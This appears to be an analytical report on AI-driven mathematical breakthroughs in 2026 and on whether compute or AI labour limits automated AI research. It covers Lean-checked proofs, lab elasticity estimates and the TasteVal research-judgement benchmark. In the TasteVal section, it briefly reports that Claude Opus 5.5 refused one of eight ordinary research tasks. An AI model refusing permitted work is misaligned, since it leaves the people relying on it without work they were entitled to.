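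These results took far less work than Navier–Stokes. Almost all came from one agent responding to one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). On average, each used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

The most striking exception is a proof about the Riemann zeta function. The inputs at which this function equals zero, called its zeros, determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros that matter lie on one line, where a coordinate called the real part equals 1/2. Until October, nobody could rule out zeros in any strip of fixed width beside that line. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that none has a real part above 7/8. This result, called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, limits the error in the standard estimate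 of the number of primes below *x* to roughly *x*<sup>7/8</sup>. The full hypothesis would limit it to roughly *x*<sup>1/2</sup>. OpenAI says this proof did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took much longer than three hours.

Later that month, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. The hypothesis was that even the best method needs about 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps in the worst case, for some constant *c* above zero. The new algorithm takes 2<sup>*o*(*n*)</sup> steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. OpenAI released its refutation on October 26 with a proof checked in Lean, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as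 Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input. Two companies reached the same result at almost the same time, which suggests that it did not depend on one lucky run.

### The Riemann hypothesis in November

In August, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

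On November 20, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge began in a simpler setting, then steered the work towards one where he thought he could combine two ideas, and that Claude contributed a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams thinks is probably more than people had ever written in the language. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers and confirmed it the next day. Also on November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which the fluid breaks down without an outside force.

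Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had estimated a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

### djbinder's count of solved problems

To measure overall progress, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and then checked when each one was resolved. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months before December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

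At that rate, 64 of these problems would be solved in a year, 16 times the old record and at least 70 times the average since 1992. But the rate can't last, because it would use up the whole list in about 19 months. The list is also a backlog built up over decades, so the count measures how quickly AI is clearing old problems more than how quickly mathematics is advancing. Mentions also reflect attention, and a problem can be famous without being especially hard or important.

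djbinder found no support for the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, where a computer can try many cases and needs only one to disprove a general claim. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in the October release. Several of the famous results do construct something, such as a flow that breaks down or a fast algorithm. But the Riemann hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many zeros, so checking individual cases could not have proved it.

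### How the systems search

OpenAI had its agents try many approaches at once, whereas a mathematician usually tries them one after another. The official Navier–Stokes problem accepts either a proof that flows without an outside force always stay smooth or a proof that flows with an outside force can break down, and OpenAI assigned the two possibilities to separate groups. Much of the work in such a search produces nothing useful, but searching in parallel saves time when nobody knows which approach will succeed.

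If each of *N* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas, so real attempts are not independent and the true chances are lower than the formula gives. OpenAI encouraged its groups to take different approaches. It also had them share partial results, which the formula leaves out. Agents sent 2.7 million messages within their groups while working on Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI later used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that went on to find the proof. Some of the work was therefore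 serial, because agents had to find insights before anyone could share them, and the decision to concentrate on Navier–Stokes had to wait for the Euler solution.

Even so, one agent working day and night would have needed a century to do 880,000 hours of work, so the work was split among many agents. A company can't split up the training of a model in this way, because the steps have to run in sequence.

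Thousands of attempts are of little use if people have to read them all to find the correct one. Lean checks proofs automatically. A mathematician or an AI system writes a proof as a series of formal steps, and a small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows from the definitions and from results already proved. Tsoukalas and colleagues built an agent that uses this check throughout its search, with a language model proposing strategies and Lean verifying each step, as The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) explains. In May 2026, the agent solved nine of the 353 open problems it tried from a collection posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem.

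Checking each step matters more as proofs get longer. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, a proof of 100 steps is entirely correct about 90% of the time, but a proof of 5,000 steps is entirely correct only 0.7% of the time. If Lean catches each faulty step as it occurs, the model can redo that step at once, which adds only slightly to the work per step.

Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Experts still have to compare the theorem in the code with the original problem, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. This comparison is often much less work than reading the proof. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement of the quasi-Riemann result takes only nine lines and uses the zeta function as Lean's standard library defines it, so there are few places where an error could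 occur.

Machine checking also lets strangers contribute. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems, 1,939 of them stated in Lean, and invites anyone to set an AI agent to work on one. A proof checker verifies the submitted proofs, so the site needs no referee.

### Thinking also takes hardware

AI mathematicians use inference compute for every line of reasoning. Willison calculated that the roughly 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents wrote across all the problems they attempted in September would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives gave a similar figure, "millions of dollars", on a call with reporters.

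The October results were far cheaper. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each took between 1 million and 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. The model failed on nearly ten problems for each one on which it got a result. If failures cost as much as successes, the total was about $1,000 to $11,000 per result. Either way, Navier–Stokes took thousands of times as many tokens as a typical October result, so the hardest problems can still be very expensive to work on.

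They take little computation compared with training a large model, however. By the usual approximation, a model does two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it writes. If OpenAI's model used a trillion parameters for each token, more than forty times as many as Reflection's model Beam, writing 130 billion tokens would take about 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, less than a tenth of what Reflection used to pretrain Beam. This estimate leaves out the text the agents read, which could add a lot, but it shows that a few thousand copies of a model can do a great deal of thinking with the computation of one modest training run.

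Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, called the Navier–Stokes effort a "very expensive process" but said such costs tend to drop as companies become more efficient, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

When AI does the reasoning in mathematics, its speed depends on the number of chips and how well the model uses them. Adding chips helps mathematics more directly than it helps machine learning, because a company with twice as many chips can try twice as many problems in the same time and doesn't have to wait weeks to learn which attempts worked.

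### Experiments in mathematics

Some mathematics relies on computation much as machine learning relies on experiments. In 2013, Guo Luo and Thomas Hou simulated a fluid swirling inside a cylinder and saw signs that the Euler equations could break down there. The simulation wasn't a proof, but it helped other mathematicians decide where to look. AlphaEvolve works entirely by trial, running each program it writes and keeping the ones that score best. OpenAI's agents could also run code while they worked on Navier–Stokes.

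Most such computations are small. The mathematician Aaron Pixton (2026) uses language models to write programs that compute examples, and describes this as extremely standard coding. A few examples can rule out a bad conjecture in minutes. Numerical simulations of fluids can take much longer, and mathematicians who depend on them may benefit less from faster reasoning. Most of mathematics is therefore limited by thinking, though not every problem is.

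### The time people still need

People still choose most of the problems and set up the search. OpenAI's staff decided to move thousands of agents to Navier–Stokes, and Alpöge guided Claude towards the setting in which the Riemann proof worked. AI has reduced this role in some cases. A single prompt was enough for most of the October results, although somebody had already written down the problems.

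For many mathematicians, AI has saved little time overall. Pixton wrote in August that the tasks AI speeds up had never taken much of his time, so the speedup made little difference. AI that improved his understanding would help more. He thinks it began to do so in 2026, though the effect was still small. This fits dynomight's estimate of a 50% gain in productivity. dynomight also points out that as long as doing mathematics includes understanding it, the speed at which people understand limits the whole process, however good AI becomes. But they think work could go a lot faster even with that limit.

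Alpöge tried to produce a version of the Riemann proof that people could read, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, 2026). A mathematician who read ten pages a day would need 68 years to finish it. People know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet know why. People can understand shorter proofs faster. Human experts had unpacked the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks of its release (Quanta Magazine, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026).

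Bessis argues that understanding was always the real product of mathematics, and that theorems are only part of it. One of his own best theorems was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the definitions that made it simple to express. Those definitions later appeared in a 700-page book by other mathematicians, and Bessis used one of them to solve a classical problem. His profession rewarded him for that solution, although he considers the definitions the better work.

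In *Letter to a worried student*, Madore (2026) goes further and says that solving problems serves no purpose unless people understand the answers. In an open letter quoted in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (Frank, 2026), a group of prominent mathematicians calls problem-solving a tool for reaching conceptual insight and warns that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy fertile ground for new ideas.

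If we measure mathematical progress by how much people understand, it has sped up much less than if we count solved problems. People would then be the bottleneck, and more chips would help little unless AI also became good at explaining. But AI can use a theorem before people understand it. Four other papers in the October release cite the quasi-Riemann result. OpenAI's work on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions (whether an algorithm can determine if an equation has a solution in fractions) depends on two other new results from the same release.

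Some evidence suggests that the AI proofs contain ideas worth learning. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used the trick, in ways he called deeply creative, to solve two problems that he considered as far apart as they could be. He had not seen that it could solve either one.

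Mathematicians' need for understanding complicates the comparison with machine learning. An AI company can use a better training method without knowing why it works, as long as tests show that it does. A mathematician who has a correct but unreadable proof may feel that most of the work remains. The gap between the two fields is therefore smaller when progress is measured by what each field wants from its research than when solved problems are compared with the pace of AI development.

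### Whether cheap checking explains the difference

AI may have advanced quickly in mathematics because answers there are easy to check, rather than because mathematics needs no experiments. Frank gives both reasons, arguing that machines good at applying formal rules step by step were always going to do well in mathematics, and that the rest of science needs experiments whose results AI can't anticipate. *Brute intelligence* emphasizes checking, and suggests that AI can now handle almost anything people can turn into a problem to reason through, calculate and test.

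Easy checking helps AI practise on problems during training and search for proofs, because agents can discard false leads without waiting for a person. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, so a formal proof checker isn't essential for the search. But the model's ability may still come from the checkable problems it practised on.

The two explanations partly overlap, because an experiment is a way of checking an idea. Machine learning also has automatic checks. For example, a program can measure a new model's pretraining loss very precisely without a human judge. But somebody has to train the model first, which can take weeks and thousands of chips. If automatic checking were enough, machine learning should have sped up about as much as mathematics. The speedup seems to depend on how much time and computation each check takes, and in machine learning those go mostly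 into running the experiment.

The difference matters more for training. A model can practise on millions of mathematical problems for the price of a few large machine learning experiments, so today's AI may be better at mathematics than at choosing research directions in machine learning. If so, part of the gap comes from a lack of skill, and AI companies could narrow it by finding cheaper ways for models to practise research, even if experiments took as long as before. If experiments are the limit, such practice would help only by teaching AI to choose fewer or better ones.

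Work that needs no experiments but is hard to check could help distinguish between the explanations. Finding good definitions is an example, since no program can be used to check whether a definition will be fruitful. If the absence of experiments were enough for rapid progress, AI should be transforming this work too. Bessis considers it the hardest part of mathematics, and dynomight found in October that AI was still bad at some parts of the process. These accounts support the explanation based on ease of checking, but they are personal reports from a period when the best models were changing every few months and some were not public.

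The wave may also have been sudden because mathematicians had accumulated thousands of clearly stated problems. A model slightly too weak to solve any of them would not have appeared in the record of solved problems, and a somewhat better model could then solve hundreds within weeks. The models that succeeded in September and November came from machine learning research, which involves experiments and training runs. A twofold increase in the pace of AI development and a sixteenfold increase in famous problems solved could therefore reflect the same underlying progress.

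If so, the rate of solutions should fall once AI has solved the problems it can, and rise again when a better model arrives. OpenAI thinks a similarly large number of advances could conceivably come in pretraining as soon as 2027. Machine learning has a backlog too, but much of it consists of ideas that need compute to test, and a better model can't test those by thinking alone.

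## What the past records of AI labs show

AI companies have hired researchers and bought chips for more than a decade, while computation has become far cheaper relative to wages. Their response to this price change could show how easily compute and thinking replace each other (the elasticity of substitution), without relying on an estimate from manufacturing. When the price of computation halves relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use four times as much compute per researcher if the elasticity is 2, and compute will take up more of its budget. If the elasticity is 0.5, the company will use only 1.4 times as much, and compute's share will shrink.

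### Four companies from 2014 to 2024

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* applies this reasoning to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu assembled 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. DeepMind's records start in 2014 and OpenAI's in 2016, while Anthropic and DeepSeek contribute only a few recent years. For a company with constant elasticity of substitution σ, cost minimisation implies

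ln(*K*/*L*) = constant + σ ln(*w*/*c*),

where *K* is research compute, *L* is the number of employees, *w* is the wage and *c* is the price of computation. Whitfill and Wu let the constant differ between companies, so the estimate of σ comes from changes within each company over time.

They estimated σ at 2.58, which would make compute and people strong substitutes. The standard error was 0.34 from the regression alone and 0.66 after they allowed for guesswork in the data.

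Whitfill and Wu then replaced total compute with the number of large experiments a company could run, defining a large experiment as a fixed fraction of the size of the company's training runs. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, more thinking would add nothing without more large experiments.

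The two results differ because computation became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. As the price of computation fell, companies used so much more of it per employee that its share of their spending rose, as it would if computation and people were substitutes. But the largest training runs grew faster than the price of computation fell. If that price halves while the largest run grows tenfold, an experiment at 1% of the largest run's size costs five times as much as before. Large experiments therefore became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies did not shift spending from experiments to people, as they would have if the two were substitutes.

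Whether the model permits self-sustaining acceleration depends largely on which version is used. If σ is below 1, such acceleration is possible only if progress would also accelerate with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, abundant AI labour could be enough. Neither condition accounts for the possibility that better algorithms let experiments use less compute.

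### Problems with both estimates

Adding training compute to the equation changed the estimate of σ from one that implies strong substitutes to one that implies almost perfect complements. This is evidence against using total compute as the input, because the estimate should not have changed if total compute were the right one. But the estimate for large experiments rests on weaker data.

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year spent one dollar on it for every three on training, the ratio that The Information, a technology news outlet, had reported for OpenAI's 2024 spending. The number of large experiments therefore never changes in their data. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, so relative prices can explain only the number of employees. An elasticity near zero then means that, for a given amount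 of training compute, headcount hardly varied with wages and compute prices, which is weak evidence about whether researchers can replace experiments with thought. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed much over time.

The ratio for 2024 is uncertain. Denain and Wu later estimated that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute that year, so OpenAI spent about nine times as much on everything else. Both estimates could be biased if the ratio changed over the decade, but an error by the same factor every year would only change the constant in the equation.

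The table shows how the estimates change with the sample and the data. The standard errors, in brackets, allow for uncertainty in the inputs.

| Sample or method | σ with total compute | σ with large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
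| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar to the main ones. But 0.89 is below 1, so changing how compute prices are measured moved even the simple version's estimate from strong substitutes to slight complements. The bottleneck would be mild, because with equal weights on compute and people, research could become about 300 times faster before reaching a ceiling, compared with 5.7 times for the manufacturing figure of 0.7.

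The price of compute is hard to measure because researchers are paying for experiments. If better algorithms halve the arithmetic an experiment needs, the experiment becomes cheaper even if chip rents stay the same. The effective price of compute would then have fallen further than chip rents, and the same rise in compute per employee would imply a lower elasticity.

The other inputs also involve guesswork. The headcounts include sales and operations staff. DeepMind and OpenAI published their total spending on staff for some years, but Whitfill and Wu had to estimate the remaining wages from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. They also had to guess which chips each company used.

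Even with better data, some problems would remain. Wages, compute prices, headcounts and training runs all followed strong trends over the decade, so it is hard to tell which of them caused companies to use more compute per employee. Factors outside the model could also bias the estimates. For instance, if researchers became better at using compute, both their wages and their compute use could rise, which would look like a response to prices. To address this, Whitfill and Wu used local wages for skilled workers to isolate changes in pay that came from outside the companies. The estimates were similar, at 2.77 for total compute and 0.13 for large experiments, although local wages were only a borderline predictor of relative prices in the second case.

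The method also assumes that companies could buy as many chips as they wanted at the going price. A company waiting for a delivery would have less compute per employee than it wanted at that price. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Returns to research in three subfields

Progress would accelerate under full automation only if the ratio *r* is above 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring research effort by the publications in each subfield. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9.

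The estimates are very uncertain. For language models, the 90% interval runs from about 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two subfields include values well below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

Publications are an imperfect measure of effort because ideas move between fields. Language models use techniques from computer vision, but a count of language papers misses the work that produced those techniques. The error matters if effort in the neighbouring field grew at a different rate. Progress is also hard to track. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each subfield, so they had to assume it was constant.

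The average estimate of λ, which measures how much faster research goes with more labour, is 1.40 across the three subfields, which is implausibly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make research 2.6 times faster, even though some of them would surely duplicate one another's work. This is a reason to distrust calculations that use λ and β separately, though the ratio *r* = λ/β could still be about right if the errors in λ and β offset each other.

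Compute also grew rapidly while researchers were making these advances. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that some gains credited to better software may have depended on larger training runs, in which case *r* would be lower for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. The true value could also be higher than estimated, partly because most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining.

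Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* for OpenAI from its compute spending and staff numbers, and got about 0.95. They put compute's share of the research budget at roughly two thirds. If research follows a Cobb-Douglas function with those weights, labour can contribute only a third of the return when compute stays fixed. All their central estimates of *r* then fall below 1, and the range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6. The estimates could rise above 1 again if experiments needed less compute.

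### Algorithmic gains that depend on scale

An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find where this gain came from. They removed algorithmic improvements from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most individual improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

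The benefits of the changes also overlapped. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch from the LSTM (an older design for language models) to the transformer, made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Even after adding published estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

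Most of the missing gain appeared when they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. To reach a modest loss, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer, and to reach a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the compute of leading models in 2023:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
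| Better division of compute between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Other changes, whose value does not depend on scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | About 3,360-fold |

In total, efficiency doubled nearly 12 times, and just over 10 of those doublings came from the two changes that help more at larger scale.

When an algorithm's advantage increases with scale, growth in compute can look like algorithmic progress. A laboratory that adopted the transformer in 2017 and discovered nothing afterwards would still appear to improve its algorithms every year, but only as long as it kept training larger models, because the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with scale. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of a series of increasingly large modern transformers rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

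A lab with a fixed stock of chips could still make progress. If it already had enough compute for large models and found an improvement as important as the transformer, it would get the full benefit at that scale. But without more chips, the benefit would no longer grow by itself from year to year.

The effect on the return to research could be large. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach's team that algorithmic efficiency for pretraining improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If research effort tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return would be 0.83 at frontier scale and 0.37 at small scale. Neither figure directly describes a large company whose compute has stopped growing, because the small-scale figure comes from models far smaller than such a company could train.

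Gundlach and colleagues also extrapolated a long way, from experiments on transformers with at most 29 million parameters. The transformer's measured advantage over LSTMs depends heavily on how well they tuned the LSTMs, which few researchers have tried to scale. When they varied the estimated difference in scaling by 25% either way, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. They did not test changes to training data, and their study ends in 2023, before long chains of reasoning and large-scale practice on tasks became major sources of progress.

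### A forecast in which only experiments matter

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked how AI progress would change if compute grew more slowly. They measured progress by METR's time horizon, which they modeled as depending on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In their model, experiments alone determine how fast algorithms improve, so adding researchers, human or AI, doesn't speed up that improvement.

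If compute for training and for experiments grows at the same rate, the model gives

growth of time horizon = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%, about 0.45 by their estimate. The 1 in the brackets represents larger training runs, and λ/β represents the better algorithms that come from more experiments. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

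Whitfill and colleagues combined this with OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

To check part of the model, they compared language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training method was nearly the same. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as the model required. The gains seemed to taper off for the largest language models, which would make the delays longer. The results support the assumed link between training compute and ability, but they do not test whether experiments alone drive algorithmic progress.

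Whitfill and colleagues also added human researchers to the model. Halving compute growth then reduced time-horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. The difference is small partly because they assumed that staff grows only 1.6-fold a year. If AI made effective labour grow tenfold a year, labour's contribution to growth would be about five times as large and might make up for much of the lost compute.

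The strict version of the model has not fitted recent progress well. The model started from a time horizon that had doubled every seven months since 2019, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* puts the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. At OpenAI, compute and the time horizon had previously grown at nearly the same rate, roughly threefold a year. To explain the faster trend, compute would have to be growing about 16-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic in November 2026, and cheaper computation can't make up the difference. New training methods or AI labour may explain it, but we can't tell which from the trend alone.

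### Why past hiring is a poor guide to AI labour

The labour in all these records is almost entirely human. Whitfill and Wu treat all employees as equivalent, so even a perfect estimate of their σ would describe the effect of adding staff, not of making researchers faster or more capable.

Between 2014 and 2024, compute per employee rose enormously. Abundant AI labour would have the opposite effect, giving a laboratory far more thinking for each unit of research compute, which none of these companies had experienced.

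Compute and staff both grew steadily, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to progress. In Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. The table uses these growth rates in a Cobb-Douglas function and varies only the weight on compute.

| Weight on compute | *r* when both inputs grow | *r* when compute is fixed |
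|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.17 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.09 |

Every row fits the same historical growth rates. The return when both inputs grow barely depends on the weight, but the return to labour alone varies tenfold. Ho and Whitfill based their weight of two thirds on OpenAI's spending. That spending reflects the true weight only if OpenAI knew how useful each input was and could buy as much of each as it wanted.

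A period in which compute stopped growing while labour increased would be more informative, but there has been none. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which Epoch AI notes is slower than in 2023 but still very fast.

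Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies create the missing variation by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and research compute. Because this would be expensive with human researchers, they propose varying the amount of AI labour instead, which would also test the input that matters most for the future. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both.

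## Controlled tests of AI research judgement

Researchers can't use company records to separate the effect of thinking from that of compute, because both grew together. They can avoid this problem by giving people and AI systems the same task and the same research compute. If one gets further, better thinking has replaced experiments that the other would have needed.

AI researchers use the term *research taste* for the judgement needed to make choices that have no obvious right answer. *TastyBench* divides it into strategic taste, which is choosing which problem to work on, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. The best AI systems now beat experts at some tactical choices, but agents have done badly at answering open questions and inventing methods.

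### Eight tasks on one chip

*TasteVal*, a benchmark by Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn, tests tactical choices. Its eight numerically scored tasks include selecting pretraining data, training and fine-tuning language models, and modelling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that models can't learn the answers, but they published an example task that is not in the benchmark. In it, the researcher selects 500 million tokens from 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and trains a model with 33.5 million parameters on them. All nine languages count equally, but the pool holds over a hundred times as much Chinese as Zulu. The researcher has to decide which pages are junk and how often to repeat the scarce Zulu text.

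The person or model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A separate AI agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the result. The Researcher then designs the next experiment. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in the results should come from the choice and interpretation of experiments, not from programming skill. An AI monitor checks each description to ensure the Researcher isn't leaving research decisions to the Coder.

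Each attempt can use 40 hours of chip time within 120 hours overall. Only the hours when the chip is busy count towards the 40, so the Researcher can think between experiments without using compute. The Researcher sees a score on one dataset, but the final result depends on a second, hidden dataset.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading the relevant research first, and did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. The comparison favours the people, because the baseline for each task is the best human attempt, while a model's result is its average over six attempts at the task.

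### How the efficiency figure works

The main measure is the *compute multiplier*:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needs to reach a score / compute the model needs to reach the same score

If the expert finishes at 40 hours and the model passes the expert's final score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model never passes that score, the comparison uses the model's final score. An expert who passed it after 10 hours would give the model a multiplier of 10/40 = 0.25. The overall figure is a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1. When a model is much weaker than the experts, Jaffe and Sherburn compare it with GPT-4 and convert the result.

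This calculation counts all 40 hours of the weaker run, even if that run stopped improving after 25. A model that reaches the expert's final score at hour 20 therefore gets a multiplier of 2, although the expert may have needed only 25 hours to reach that score. The calculation can exaggerate the expert's advantage in the same way when the model has the weaker run.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out of the whole comparison hardly changed its result.

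GPT-4, released in 2023, had a multiplier of about 0.03. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has since doubled about every three months (interval: 1.7 to 5.0 months). Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's figure, because one model's results often differ between tasks by a factor of ten or more.

Final scores improved much more slowly. Models' performance at the end of the full budget doubled every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. The two trends can differ because scores often rise slowly late in a run, so a slightly better researcher may pass the expert's final score many hours earlier.

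### Replacing experiments with thought

A researcher with a multiplier of 2 gets the same result in half the time on the same chip. In the CES formula, this is like doubling research compute, *K*, rather than adding labour, *L*. Under the manufacturing estimate, the gain from unlimited labour had a ceiling of 5.7. If better judgement also made each hour of compute worth 2.3 hours, the ceiling would rise to about 13. This supports Davidson's argument that smarter labour differs from more labour. But the calculation assumes that the gain from judgement applies to all of a laboratory's research compute, and that the laboratory's own researchers choose experiments no better than the recruited experts.

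Even the best researcher has to run some experiments. If a task requires one two-hour training run, someone who chose experiments perfectly would be at most 20 times as efficient as someone who needed 40 hours.

More thinking by the same model may also help. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It searched the literature more widely, predicted results in advance and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its efficiency rose by an estimated factor of 1.38, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, which would mean no gain.

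The extra thinking raised the total cost by 53%, or very roughly $140 per attempt. A 1.38-fold gain would save about 11 of the 40 chip-hours, worth less than $30 at the rental price used in the study. A company that could easily rent more chips would have little reason to pay for the extra thinking, but a company short of chips or time might find it worthwhile.

A researcher who could predict an experiment's result would not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts and asked models to predict each score from the results up to that point. The simplest guess is that the next score will equal the last one. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because repeated runs differ by chance. Models closed about half of the gap between the simple guess's error and this unavoidable error. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by October 2030.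 For now, reasoning can replace some of the information that even small experiments provide, but far from all of it.

Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than this variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result.

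### Inventing a training method

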